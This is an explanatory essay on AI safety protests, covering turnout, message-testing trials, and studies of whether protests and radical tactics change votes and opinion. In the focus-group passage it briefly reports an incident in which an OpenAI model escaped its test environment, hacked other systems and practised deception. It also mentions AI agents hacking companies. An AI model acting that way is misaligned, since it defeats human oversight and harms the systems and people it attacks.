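# What social movement research and past campaigns suggest about AI safety protests

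## AI safety protests and the little that is known about them directly

AI safety protests are demonstrations by people who want governments and companies to slow or stop the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. They began in 2023 with a handful of people and grew into marches of several hundred in 2026. Some protesters fear that an AI system more capable than people could escape human control and cause human extinction. Others are worried about jobs, surveillance, children or the environment. The best-known demand is a pause, meaning an agreed or imposed halt to training AI systems above some limit on capability.

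Activists and critics disagree about whether AI safety protests work. Settling this would take evidence of how the protests change news coverage, public opinion, votes, law or company decisions. That evidence is scarce. The existing data are crowd counts, some opinion polls, and a few experiments on which messages about AI make people want to act.

### The groups and their marches

The idea of a pause took hold in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, published an open letter asking for a halt to giant AI experiments, which more than 30,000 people signed. Around the same time, an engineer in Utrecht named Joep Meindertsma began coordinating online with like-minded people and PauseAI was formed, according to the Indian science magazine Shaastra. The group's British branch calls for a global pause on frontier research until developers know how to build powerful AI safely.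 PauseAI forbids its members to break the law, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* PauseAI US is a separate organisation with a similar demand. Stop AI opposes the building of superintelligence and practises nonviolent civil disobedience. A few other activists have gone on hunger strike.

PauseAI UK's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023, had two participants. On 28 February 2026, according to PauseAI (2026), more than 300 people marched from OpenAI's London office through King's Cross to the offices of Google and Meta. The marchers wanted the heads of the leading AI companies to say publicly that they would support a pause, as a first step towards binding international regulation. A volunteer's account on the website of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, *March Against the Machines* (Extinction Rebellion UK, 2026), puts the turnout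 in the "thousands". The lower figure is easier to believe, since PauseAI helped to organise the march and had no reason to undercount it, and the group gave the same number in a later review, *One year of PauseAI UK*.

The counts for the end of the year are less reliable. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, reported around 1,000 people at a PauseAI rally on 21 November and hundreds at a march through London on 5 December. Mills writes for Auton AI News, a small specialist site, and the article omits where the November rally took place and how either crowd was counted. Kumar (2026), in *ఏఐ వద్దంటూ రోడ్డెక్కిన జనం*, written in Telugu for an Indian news site, confirms the December march and its route from the BBC to Downing Street, but not its size. American crowds can be much smaller. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San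 Francisco*, counted about two dozen people outside a large technology conference on 17 September.

The marchers had different aims. PauseAI ran the February march with Pull the Plug, a new group that objects to the harms of AI products already in use, and a speaker quoted in Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* told the crowd, "We do not agree on everything." Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion led the December march, whose theme was regulation and democratic control. In its invitation to that march, *Let People Control AI*, Pull the Plug complained about copyright, misinformation, privacy, public services and the environment. A count of the year's marchers therefore includes some people who came for reasons other than supporting a pause.

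All of these numbers are tiny compared with how many people tell pollsters they are concerned about AI. In October 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, a report by the polling partnership AP-NORC, found that 64% of US adults held that view and only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. In Britain, 72% of people told the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023. Agreeing with a pollster takes little effort, and a person who thinks AI is developing too fast may still oppose a halt. Still, the protesters' problem seems to be mobilisation, or turning people who share a concern into people who act on it, rather than a lack of sympathisers. Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, has suggested that one reason is that people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting".

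### From a march to safer AI

For a protest to reduce the risk from AI, several things have to happen in turn. People must turn up. Journalists must cover the protest, and the coverage must raise the salience of AI, which is how much the issue matters to people compared with other issues. People may also change which side they take. Politicians must then fear losing votes, or companies fear for their reputation, enough to change a law or a decision. Finally, the change must make AI safer, and whether it does is a question about AI policy that can't be answered by studying protests.

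A study typically covers one or two of these links. A crowd count covers the first, and a poll taken after a march might cover opinion but not law. A weak link also makes the whole chain less likely to hold. If each of four links independently had an even chance of holding, the chain would hold about one time in sixteen.

Some AI safety campaigning tries to influence decision-makers directly rather than through voters. The February march addressed chief executives, and PauseAI pointed out that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had already said he would support a pause in principle. PauseAI also held a conference at the European Parliament, after which several participants met their own representatives. Such meetings can influence a law without any change in public opinion, so if a law did follow, it would be hard to tell how much the protests had contributed.

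Protests can also backfire. Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that if safety advocates make AI a mass public concern, they will not be able to control what the public does with it. Leicht expects such a movement to become dominated by crude slogans and to push unworkable proposals into the policy debate. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, told Transformer that in an alliance with broader anti-AI groups, people with a poor grasp of the subject would outnumber the rest, and gave the quarrel over data centres' water use as an example. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, replied that technical and policy people underrate the public's ability to follow complicated subjects, but found the worry about political polarisation more reasonable. PauseAI US shares that worry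 and tries to keep its message acceptable to both American parties. The dispute is mostly about what happens after protests win public attention, and neither side has offered data from an AI protest to settle it.

### What a movement needs in order to grow

Social Change Lab's survey of the field, *AI Is on the March. Is the AI Safety Movement Ready?* (Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel, 2025), describes a movement that was small, badly short of money, concentrated in rich countries and split between people who work on present harms and people who work to prevent extinction. It describes most advocacy as the work of insiders and "disconnected from broader public energy". It still suggests that social movements might suit AI well, because the technology changes fast and unpredictably and crowds can react sooner than institutions.

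In an article of June 2025, Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?*, Social Change Lab listed five conditions that in its view decide whether a movement takes off:

- Grievances, meaning a shared sense that something is unjust. In 2025 the Lab judged people "more infatuated with AI than fearful of it".
- Trigger events, which are disasters or injustices that suddenly bring people into an existing movement. The Chernobyl accident did this for the campaign against nuclear power. AI had not yet had one.
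- Leaders and narratives. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, had warned of human extinction, and the news had moved on.
- Resources such as funding, networks and media attention.
- Political opportunities, here a growing appetite for regulating large technology companies, set against the industry's lobbying.

The list is useful for sorting observations but weak for forecasting. Its examples, including the civil rights movement and Greta Thunberg's school strikes, come from movements that grew. Without a count of movements that met all five conditions and still failed to grow, nobody can tell how much the conditions explain.

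Events in September 2026 roughly tested the second condition. News stories about AI agents hacking companies appeared alongside a widely reported warning of a 10% chance of human extinction by the end of the decade. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days. PauseAI had already argued in an appeal for donations, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, that the capacity to use a political opening "has to exist before the window opens". In the same appeal, it acknowledged that its own money would run out in October.

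The surge is the best sign so far that a trigger event can bring people to this cause. It also shows how few of the people who sign up go on to protest. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, then at most one in twenty of the new supporters attended the November rally, which reportedly drew 1,000 people.

### Which messages make people want to act

The most direct evidence on mobilisation comes from a randomised trial that Social Change Lab ran in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults. The trial tested 11 arguments about AI, each based on a different harm, including environmental damage, job losses, biased algorithms, surveillance and extinction, and measured how willing people were to act. Willingness was highest for environmental harm and lowest for extinction, the Lab reported in Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026). Job loss, the harm people mention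 most often without prompting, came well below environmental harm.

On the trial's index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The index evidently measures the harms relative to one another, since the most mobilising harm scored exactly 100. Extinction's score of 14 is therefore not the percentage of readers who were ready to act, and it does not predict turnout at a march about extinction.

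The trial's strengths are that the researchers registered their plan in advance and measured behaviour as well as intentions. By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. But that figure pools people who had read arguments about different harms, so it does not show which harm persuaded people most. The petition also asked for regulation, which is a milder request than a pause.

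The Lab also has an interest in the result. It announced the findings in an article that urges foundations to pay for campaigns against data centres and praises Climate Emergency Fund for moving more than a third of its 2026 grants to groups organising around data centres and AI. The Lab listed the same fund among its recent donors in a proposal on Manifund, a site where donors finance charitable projects. This interest is a reason to want someone else to repeat the work, though it doesn't make the ranking wrong.

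Anger was the emotion most closely tied to action in the trial, ahead of fear and anxiety. Campaigners should be careful with this finding because the researchers randomly assigned arguments, not anger, and people who were already inclined to act may be the ones who get angry. Evidence from outside AI is also mixed. *Moral outrage predicts the virality of petitions for change on social media*, an analysis of almost 1.3 million posts on X that linked to 24,785 petitions, found that outrage was associated with wider sharing but not with more signatures.

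*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), by Philip Trippenbach and colleagues for the Seismic Foundation, which works on public awareness of AI risk, describes an earlier test of messages on 1,063 respondents. Jobs and children did best, which differs from the later test, but existential risk did worst in both. The paper's online summary gives a partly psychological explanation: people avoid thinking about their own death, misjudge exponential growth, and find nothing in an extinction story that connects to their own lives. Because the two tests disagree about which message works best, campaigners have little basis for picking one, but the low ranking of extinction looks more reliable.

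Even that may matter less to a protest group than it seems. Both tests averaged responses across ordinary members of the public, nearly all of whom will never join a protest. A group that needs a thousand protesters depends on the few people who respond very strongly to its message, and an argument can recruit them even if it doesn't move most readers. The September surge, which followed talk of extinction, fits this explanation, but it fits equally well with the idea that real incidents had made the threat believable.

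Focus groups from that summer support the second idea. In July and August 2026 the American research firm Engagious played scripts to conservative and liberal men and women, who registered their reactions on dials as they listened. In the first round, the script supported its warnings of catastrophe with statements by the AI executives Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, the firm replaced the executives' statements with the story of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and practised deception. Listeners who had thought the catastrophic risks were guesswork now found them plausible. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with present problems such as jobs and harm to children,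 then describing the incident, and only then raising future catastrophe and the rules that might prevent it.

This evidence is only suggestive, because focus groups are small and the firm changed other parts of the script between the rounds, so the incident may not explain the whole effect. The policies on offer included government testing of AI systems, incident reports, a "kill switch" and tighter export controls on chips. Participants supported them whether or not they worried about catastrophe, which is good news for advocates of regulation. But the policies did not include a halt to training, PauseAI's central demand, so how the same people would respond to that is unknown. Some of the conservative men feared that China would not restrain itself if the United States did, and most of those men favoured a binding international agreement.

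All three tests presented messages to people who had agreed to read or listen to them. A march reaches most of the public through news reports that the marchers do not write, and it may annoy people as well as persuade them. In its proposal on Manifund, Social Change Lab said the project could fail because messages that work in a controlled setting might not mobilise anyone outside it. The Lab also proposed to study earlier campaigns over nuclear technology, genetically modified crops and biotechnology. Activists look to past campaigns too. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, finds hope in the British campaign against the slave trade, which took twenty years to win its first major law. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US draws on the climate movement's distrust of industry, but also sees the movement as a warning about what happens when a cause becomes identified with one political party.

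## Studies of whether protests change opinion, votes and policy

Past campaigns can guide AI activists only if the protests caused the changes that followed them. For most movements, nobody can show that they did. Social scientists have come closest by treating a few large American protests as natural experiments, in which a chance event, usually rain, takes the place of random assignment.

### How rain helps

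If a party gains more votes in towns that held protests than in towns that did not, the protests may have caused the difference, but people may also have protested because opinion in their town was already moving. Researchers can adjust for income, age and past voting, but not for a change in opinion that nobody measured.

Rain on the day of a protest offers a way round this problem. It keeps some people at home, but it should not otherwise affect how a town votes a year later. Researchers can therefore compare dry places with wet ones:

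Effect of protest = (vote share in dry places − vote share in wet places) ÷ (protest turnout in dry places − protest turnout in wet places)

In an example with invented numbers, 0.3% of the population joins a protest in dry towns and 0.1% in wet towns. The party that the protesters favour later wins 51% of the vote in the dry towns and 50% in the wet ones. Dividing the 1-point gap in vote share by the 0.2-point gap in protest turnout gives 5, so each extra percentage point of the population at the protest would add five points to the party's vote share.

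The method assumes that rain changes votes only by changing the number of protesters, which may not be true. Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, point out that people at a wet rally may go home less enthusiastic, and that bad weather may directly reduce news coverage. The estimated effect of crowd size would then include the effects of the crowd's mood or the rally's publicity. Places where it often rains may also vote differently from drier places, so researchers compare places with a similar usual chance of rain. They also run placebo tests, which check whether rain on days without a protest also predicts votes. If it does, something other than the protest may explain the result.

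### The Tea Party rallies of April 2009

The Tea Party was a conservative American movement that opposed taxes and big government. On 15 April 2009, the deadline for filing tax returns, between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended its rallies across the country. Madestam and colleagues compared 588 counties where it rained that day with 2,170 where it did not. Rain cut turnout by 0.082% of the population, about half the average turnout. In the 2010 elections to the House of Representatives, the Republican vote share was 1.55 percentage points higher in the dry counties.

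In the published estimate, each extra percentage point of the population at a rally was associated with 18.81 more points of Republican vote share, so an extra 0.1% of the population was associated with almost two points. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 34 points.

The researchers also estimated that each extra protester produced about 12.6 extra Republican votes. Democratic votes hardly changed, so the rallies seem mainly to have brought more Republican voters to the polls. The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The researchers put the national effect at 3.2 to 5.8 million votes, but 12.6 votes for each of the 440,000 to 810,000 protesters would come to 5.5 to 10.2 million.

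This is also one of the few studies to trace the effects of protests through to legislators' votes. Newspapers in rainy areas ran about one fewer article on the Tea Party in the week of the rallies, a drop of 20–25%. A year and a half later, strong support for the movement was about 6 percentage points higher in dry districts, compared with an average of 12%. In 2010, members of Congress from dry districts took the conservative side on about one more of the 24 votes that a conservative group used to rate them.

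The effects lasted, and Madestam and colleagues think this is because people who met at the rallies went on to form local groups. Dry counties had more local organisers than wet ones, a difference of about 13% of the average, and roughly twice the turnout at the next year's rallies. If they are right, a protest may have its main effect through the organisation it leaves behind, and a poll taken the week after would miss most of that effect.

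The result passed its placebo tests. Rain on the day of the rallies did not predict how counties had voted in 2008, before the movement existed, and rain on other April dates almost never predicted votes as strongly as rain on the rally day did.

### Civil rights protests, peaceful and violent

Wasow (2020), in *Agenda Seeding*, studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972 and found that peaceful protests raised the Democratic share of the presidential vote, while violent ones lowered it. The Democratic share rose by 1.6–2.5% in counties that had a nonviolent protest within 100 miles in the two years before an election.

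The evidence on violence is stronger because it draws on variation in rainfall. After the assassination of Martin Luther King in April 1968, 137 violent protests broke out. Wasow used rainfall in the following week to estimate their effect in counties at least 90% white, and found that they lowered the Democratic vote share by 5.6 to 7.9 percentage points that November. Rain earlier or later in April, when there was little violence, had no clear effect. Simpler comparisons without rainfall data gave an estimate of only 1.6 to 1.8 points, so the size of the effect is again uncertain.

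The finding about nonviolent protest comes from matching counties with similar populations and following them over time. This is better than a raw comparison, but it can't rule out that peaceful protests took place where opinion was already shifting. People who cite the study as proof that peaceful protest wins votes are relying on the weaker half of its evidence.

Wasow explains his results by how newspapers covered the protests. Peaceful protests, especially when police or vigilantes attacked them, led newspapers to write about civil rights, while violence by protesters led them to write about riots and disorder. The share of Americans who called civil rights the country's most important problem rose from about 5% in December 1962 to 48% by the middle of 1963. AI protesters can't count on the same kind of coverage, because police are not beating them on television. Enos, a political scientist,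 warned in the Stanford Social Innovation Review against applying findings about the 1960s riots to the present, because racial politics has changed and the destruction then was far greater.

### Later studies with mixed quality

Klein Teeselink and Melios, in *Weather to protest*, applied the rain method to the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020. The Democratic vote share rose by 1.2 to 1.8 points more in counties with protests than in similar counties without them, according to King's College London's *Black Lives Matter movement had a significant and decisive impact on US politics*. But Michael Dickens, who reviewed this research in April 2025, noted that in the study's placebo tests, rain in six of nine periods without major protests also seemed to predict votes. The paper suggests that part of this pattern may arise because a wet June often follows a wet April, so the earlier rain stands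 in for the later rain. Dickens was not persuaded and left the study out of the review's main calculations.

The same study showed a problem with using counties as the unit of analysis. In its main model, each extra percentage point of the population protesting added 3.3 points to the Democratic share. When the researchers ignored the links between neighbouring counties, the figure rose to 11.9. Part of the large Tea Party estimate may likewise come from protests in neighbouring counties. This matters less to activists, who want to know the total effect across counties.

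Rain alone did not predict attendance at the Women's March of January 2017, so researchers used a statistical procedure to choose a combination of weather measures. They found that the march raised turnout in the 2018 House elections and increased the vote share of women candidates. This result is less secure than the Tea Party one because the more choices an analysis involves, the easier it is to find an effect by chance.

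The first Earth Day, on 22 April 1970, is the closest of these cases to a campaign to restrain an industry. Hungerman and Moorthy found that places where it rained that day had higher rates of birth defects ten years later, which is consistent with smaller demonstrations leading to weaker pollution control. Rain on other days had no such effect. The steps in between are less clear, because only one of five pollutants, carbon monoxide, changed significantly.

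Some studies have found no effect. One analysis found that local Black Lives Matter protests made no difference to monthly voter registrations in 2,136 American counties, possibly because people everywhere saw the protests on the news. Comparing places generally has this weakness, because if a protest affects the whole country equally, the method will find no difference between rainy and dry counties.

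### Social Change Lab's review and its critics

James Ozden and Sam Glover wrote a literature review for Social Change Lab in 2022. They had medium confidence that protest movements can shift votes by 2–5% and public opinion by up to 10%, but low confidence that movements can influence policy, because the evidence was mixed. The Lab also judged that the most effective movements achieve at least ten times as much as a typical one, so an average is a poor guide to any particular group.

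One critic objected to the review's confidence ratings, which called a claim "strong" if at least seven sound studies supported it and "medium" if three to six did. The critic pointed out that if 1,000 studies tested a useless intervention, about 50 would find a significant effect by chance, more than enough for a "strong" rating. Ozden, the Lab's founder, replied that the review was badly worded and should have referred to the proportion of studies with positive results rather than their number. All five of the review's studies on voting had found a positive effect in at least some cases, which would be extremely unlikely if protests did nothing.

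That reply is weaker than it sounds. The odds are tiny only if each study had one chance to succeed, but a study that can succeed by finding an effect "in at least some cases" has several. For example, one of the five found no effect across Europe as a whole and reported one only for Western Europe. The quality of the five also matters more than their number. Two were purely observational, the Black Lives Matter study has its placebo problem, and Wasow used rainfall to estimate the effect of violent protests but not peaceful ones. Of the five, only the Tea Party study gives solid causal evidence that peaceful protest wins votes.

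The critic also distrusted the Lab's surveys of the British public before and after climate protests by Just Stop Oil. People who have just heard about a protest may feel expected to support climate action and tell the interviewer that they do, which could hide a backlash. Ozden answered that only 18% of respondents supported the protests, so they could hardly have felt much pressure to please the interviewer. But a person can dislike protesters and still feel obliged to sound concerned about the climate. The criticism therefore stands, but it has limited effect on the Lab's conclusions because the Lab gave the surveys the least weight of all its evidence. It doesn't apply to the studies of election results, which use votes rather than answers given to an interviewer.

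### The estimate for Extinction Rebellion

Claims that protest is a cost-effective use of donations come partly from *A case for nonviolent protest* (Ozden, 2021), which estimated that Extinction Rebellion had averted 16 tonnes of greenhouse gas for every pound it spent. By that estimate, it was about 12 times as cost-effective as the Clean Air Task Force, a charity that many donors regarded as the best in the field.

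The estimate combines three effects. Ozden credited Extinction Rebellion with averting 31 tonnes per pound by persuading local councils to bring forward their net-zero targets, 6 tonnes by hastening Britain's national net-zero target, and 1.7 tonnes by strengthening another national target. For the councils, which account for most of the total, Ozden assumed that the group deserved 30% of the credit for moving the target date from 2050 to 2030, and that half of the councils would reach net zero by 2040.

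Both assumptions are guesses, and the result depends on them. If the group deserved 3% of the credit, the councils' contribution would fall from 31 tonnes to about 3. Setting a target also doesn't guarantee a reduction, and councils directly control only a small part of the emissions in their areas. Ozden's own range for this component was 0.2 to 340 tonnes per pound.

The cost estimate also favours the group. It counts the £503,513 that the group spent up to May 2019 but leaves out its activists' unpaid work, which it mainly relied on. The count ends at about the point where Ozden thought extra money no longer did much good. Because the estimate covers a famous group at its most successful, it shows how well a protest movement might do rather than what a donor to a new one should expect. Ozden had worked for Extinction Rebellion, acknowledged the risk of bias and called the piece somewhat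 speculative.

### Dickens's second look

Dickens checked the Lab's conclusions using only natural experiments, and disclosed a 2024 donation to PauseAI US and a preference for finding that protests work. Dickens concluded with 90% confidence that protests work in some contexts. He found the Lab's core claims well supported, but said the Lab had overstated the strength of some evidence and treated correlations as causes.

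Dickens pooled the Tea Party and Women's March results and estimated that each extra percentage point of the population protesting adds about 12 points of vote share. Researchers may not publish studies that find no effect. To test how this publication bias might change the estimate, Dickens paired each real result with an imaginary study of equal precision that found no effect. The estimate fell to 6.4 points, and chance alone would produce a result that large about one time in nine. This is a harsh test, since nobody knows whether such unpublished studies exist, but it shows how much the estimate depends on two papers.

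The review was too pessimistic about policy. Dickens did not assess the Lab's claim about policy, on the grounds that no natural experiment had tested it, but the Tea Party study measured how members of Congress voted. The 90% figure is for the claim that protests work "in some contexts", which one clearly successful movement would be enough to prove. A reader can therefore accept the figure and still doubt that a particular protest will achieve anything.

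In 2018, Animal Charity Evaluators, which advises donors on animal welfare, took a more cautious view of protests. Its report covered few studies and no natural experiments, because almost none existed then. Its caution fitted the evidence it had, but the later studies give some reason to be more confident about large protests.

### Large rallies and small AI marches

The most obvious difference is that AI protests are smaller than the protests in these studies. About 0.16% of the population attended the Tea Party rallies, equivalent to more than 14,000 people in a city of nine million, roughly the size of London. The reported 1,000 people at PauseAI's rally in November 2026 would be about 0.011% of such a city. Even if turnout affected votes at the same rate as in the Tea Party study, a rally that size would shift the vote by only 0.2 points, too little for researchers to detect.

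No major party in Britain or the United States stands for a pause, so a voter persuaded by a march has no obvious way to vote for one. Tea Party supporters, by contrast, could vote Republican, and civil rights supporters could vote for the party that had passed the Civil Rights Act. The extra conservative votes in Congress were on bills that one party already supported. A pause would require governments to restrain a rich industry, probably by agreement with rival countries, and none of the studies measured anything like that.

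The public's familiarity with a cause also matters. Dickens noted that all the protests studied were nationwide and American, and that causes able to draw such crowds can't have been far outside mainstream opinion. A more radical demand might be more likely to backfire. AI regulation is popular, but many people still find the idea of human extinction strange, and the studies can't show how the public reacts to a small march about an idea most people find strange.

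### Whether small protests are worth holding

Ozden acknowledged that there are almost no studies of small protests, even though most protests are small. This gap was central to an argument in the comments on *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy*, a post by Thane Ruthenis on the discussion site LessWrong. Ruthenis worried that many people would first hear about the danger from AI through what looked like a "crazy fringe" group, and would dismiss better arguments later. Ruthenis asked whether any evidence showed that protests as small as PauseAI's tend to help their cause.

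Holly Elmore of PauseAI US replied that small protests are the only way to get to big ones and that the fear of backfire had no basis. When pressed for evidence, Elmore conceded that no good dataset exists and appealed to a general understanding of how social change happens. Ruthenis had no data either, only a guess about how ordinary people see protesters. A PauseAI volunteer who had handed out flyers in busy public places had a different impression, that between a quarter and a half of people are receptive to the idea of extinction risk. But people who stop to talk to someone with flyers may not be typical of the public.

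Other commenters challenged the claim that large protests need small ones first. One had campaigned against an American internet piracy bill and a new railway station in Stuttgart, and remembered both campaigns as starting large, after wide media coverage. The commenter thought a protest group that hasn't grown for many months probably won't. Elmore said that attendance in San Francisco had stayed at about 25 to 40, though PauseAI had added other cities. Someone else replied that the Stuttgart protests drew on decades of environmental campaigning in southern Germany. Elmore then made the more modest claim that big protests nearly always depend on earlier organising, even when they seem spontaneous.

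This version is easier to defend, and it fits the Tea Party evidence that rallies leave local groups behind. One participant in the discussion gave the example of the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, which led to mass protests in Germany, which already had a strong environmental movement, but very little protest in many other countries. On this view, a small protest group is worth having mainly because it is ready when a trigger event comes. PauseAI UK's surge of sign-ups in September 2026 supports the idea, since people who were suddenly alarmed had an organisation to join.

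It doesn't show that the group's earlier protests were necessary. A mailing list and a good website might have benefited from the same surge of interest. Finding out would require following many small protest groups, including the many that disappeared, and comparing them with campaigns that organised in other ways. Nobody in the discussion knew of such a study.

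## Whether radical tactics help or harm the rest of a movement

A small group can get more news coverage by disrupting something than a large one gets by marching. In April 2023, Extinction Rebellion held a march in London at least a hundred times bigger than any protest by Just Stop Oil, a British group that blocked roads and interrupted sporting events to stop new oil and gas projects. Just Stop Oil still got more newspaper coverage that month, according to *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026).

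AI activists rarely gather more than a few hundred people, which gives them a reason to try disruptive tactics. But disruption annoys people, and they may blame groups that had no part in it. PauseAI, which stays within the law, could gain or lose from Stop AI's civil disobedience.

### Contrast and association

A movement's radical flank is the part with the most extreme tactics or demands. The radical flank effect is the change, good or bad, that this flank causes in support for the movement's moderate groups. In *Radical Flank Effects*, Haines defines radicalism by how legitimate a group's aims, language and tactics seem to outsiders, so what counts as radical depends on the audience.

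Radical tactics could help the rest of a movement by contrast. Someone who reads about activists smashing windows may find a group that only organises petitions reasonable by comparison, feel more similar to its members and so support it more. Radical tactics could also do harm by association, if the reader decides that the whole movement is unreasonable. Opponents can encourage this deliberately, as when Grant Shapps, then Britain's energy secretary, called the Labour Party the "political wing of Just Stop Oil".

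Historical cases alone can't show which mechanism is stronger. According to Social Change Lab, Haines found that white donors gave more money to moderate Black organisations in the 1960s when more radical ones were active. But *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) points out that the causation may run the other way, because radicals sometimes turn to extreme tactics when moderates are already winning the public's attention.

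### The M25 survey

Social Change Lab tried to observe the effect during a real campaign. On 4 November 2022, the polling company YouGov surveyed 1,741 British adults about Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate environmental charity. The following week, Just Stop Oil activists climbed the gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, and stopped traffic. YouGov then surveyed 1,415 of the same people again. The results appeared in Nature Sustainability as *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024).

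The questionnaire, *Radical Flank Effect Survey Questions*, asked people to rate how much they had heard about each group on a four-point scale. They used seven-point scales to rate how similar they felt to each group's activists and how much they supported its activists, goals and activities. They also gave their views on three policies: ending exploration for new fossil fuels, refusing new oil and gas licences, and paying for home insulation.

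People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil rose the most also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. Each one-point rise in awareness was associated with a rise of 0.09 points in support for the charity and 0.14 points in how similar people felt to its activists. These links are statistically significant but small. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points, so if the estimates are in the survey's own units, the blockade would account for about 0.02 points of extra support on a seven-point scale.

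Social Change Lab also reported that the share of people supporting Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, equivalent to 1.75 million more people. The average support score rose by 0.06 points, but the link between awareness and support would explain only about a third of that rise, so there isn't enough evidence to credit the blockade with all of the new supporters.

The survey had no control group of people whom the protest could not have reached, so it can't show what would have happened without the blockade. This matters because COP27, the United Nations climate summit, began on 6 November and filled the news with climate stories. The Lab thinks the summit explains why support for climate policies rose from 4.28 to 4.49. It argues that the summit can't explain the link with Friends of the Earth, because people who had heard more about Just Stop Oil became more supportive of the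 charity but not of climate policies. That makes the summit a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because people who followed the news closely that fortnight would have heard more about Just Stop Oil and probably more about Friends of the Earth too.

The questionnaire may have produced some of the contrast, as the Lab acknowledges. It introduced the two groups together, with photographs, and described one as blocking roads and the other as using petitions and legal challenges. Most people who hear about a blockade on the radio do not hear about a more moderate group straight afterwards.

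The survey's results on policy were less encouraging for activists, with greater awareness of Just Stop Oil associated with slightly lower support for climate policies, although the link was weak enough to be due to chance. There were also signs of polarisation. As people heard more about Just Stop Oil, those who already felt close to Friends of the Earth seemed to become more supportive of climate policies, while those who did not seemed to become less supportive. This pattern was clear when the Lab compared people with different levels of awareness, but not when it looked at how each person changed.

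An earlier survey is better evidence against a large backlash. In spring 2022, YouGov surveyed three separate samples of about 2,000 people for Social Change Lab, before, during and after a wave of protests by Just Stop Oil and Extinction Rebellion. Average support for Just Stop Oil's goals went from 4.61 to 4.67 on a seven-point scale, and the margin of error ruled out all but a small fall. The share of people willing to take part in climate activism rose from 8.7% to 11.3%, but after a correction for the number of outcomes tested, this rise could also have been due to chance. The war in Ukraine dominated the news at the time, so many people may hardly have noticed the protests.

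### What moderates gain in experiments

Experiments provide the missing control group. Simpson and colleagues had 2,772 people read about two invented groups in the same movement. One group either marched peacefully or used radical tactics. The other was moderate and was described the same way every time. In the climate version, the radical tactics consisted of damaging fossil fuel companies' property and throwing stones and bottles at their employees' cars.

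The moderate group gained support when the other group was violent. In the climate experiment, the moderate group's average support score rose from 69.3 to 73.2, and readers became more willing to sign its petition or attend its events. They also rated its tactics as less radical, as the contrast explanation predicts. Support for climate policy in general did not fall.

The researchers acknowledge that their design favours contrast, because people read about the second group right after the first. With a longer gap, a bad impression of the radicals might have spread to the moderates instead. Brent Simpson, who led these experiments, also co-wrote the M25 paper, so the two research teams overlap.

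*The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) reports two similar experiments with different results. In Britain, 485 people read an article about a campaign for greener food at a university. Average support for a moderate group rose from 3.36 to 4.12 on a seven-point scale when the article paired it with a violent group. In the United States, 455 people read about a campaign against fracking, and the moderates' gain was too small to distinguish from chance. In that experiment, the violent group had less support when it was paired with moderates (1.91) than with another violent group (2.70).

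These results conflict less than they seem to. The American moderates also scored slightly higher alongside a violent group, and the gain was clear among sympathisers with the environmental cause. If sympathisers react most strongly to tactics, a radical flank may mainly move existing supporters from one group to another rather than win new ones.

Two other experiments found no benefit for moderates. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a study of 8,001 French citizens, tested a peaceful march, an office occupation, a transport blockade and damage to infrastructure. The extreme actions did not increase support for a more moderate climate group. In Germany, *Worth the Risk?* (Joly, Wagner and Carstens, 2025) had about 1,700 people read about a climate protest beside the transport ministry in Berlin, where protesters either stood in a park or blocked the street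 next to it. The blockade did not change how readers felt about Fridays for Future, a moderate youth movement that most Germans would already have known.

Moderates therefore can't rely on radical tactics to help them. The benefit appears when people read about both groups together and one of them is violent, and it often disappears otherwise. These experiments also give little support to the fear of guilt by association, since none reported that a moderate group became less popular. But French participants who read about the extreme protests became less willing to join the climate movement, and moderate groups need recruits as much as radical ones do.

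### Disliking the protesters and backing the cause

In nearly all the research, disruption makes the protesters who use it less popular. The German readers gave the protesters in the park an average of 8.0 on an 11-point scale, but 5.9 when they blocked the road. In *The activist's dilemma*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) found that people judged extreme protests immoral, so they felt less emotional connection with the protesters, identified with them less and, in turn, supported them less. The six experiments covered movements as different as animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business.

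It is less clear whether people also turn against the cause. Feinberg and colleagues found that bad feeling towards the protesters reduced support for their central cause, largely regardless of what people had believed before. The French experiment found the same for climate policies, with bigger losses for more extreme protests. But the German blockade did not change support for the protesters' demands. Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes a study of 178 Australian students and 511 Britons. The British participants became more concerned about climate change, and more inclined to act, after reading about activists who blockaded and spray-painted a building than after reading about a peaceful rally.

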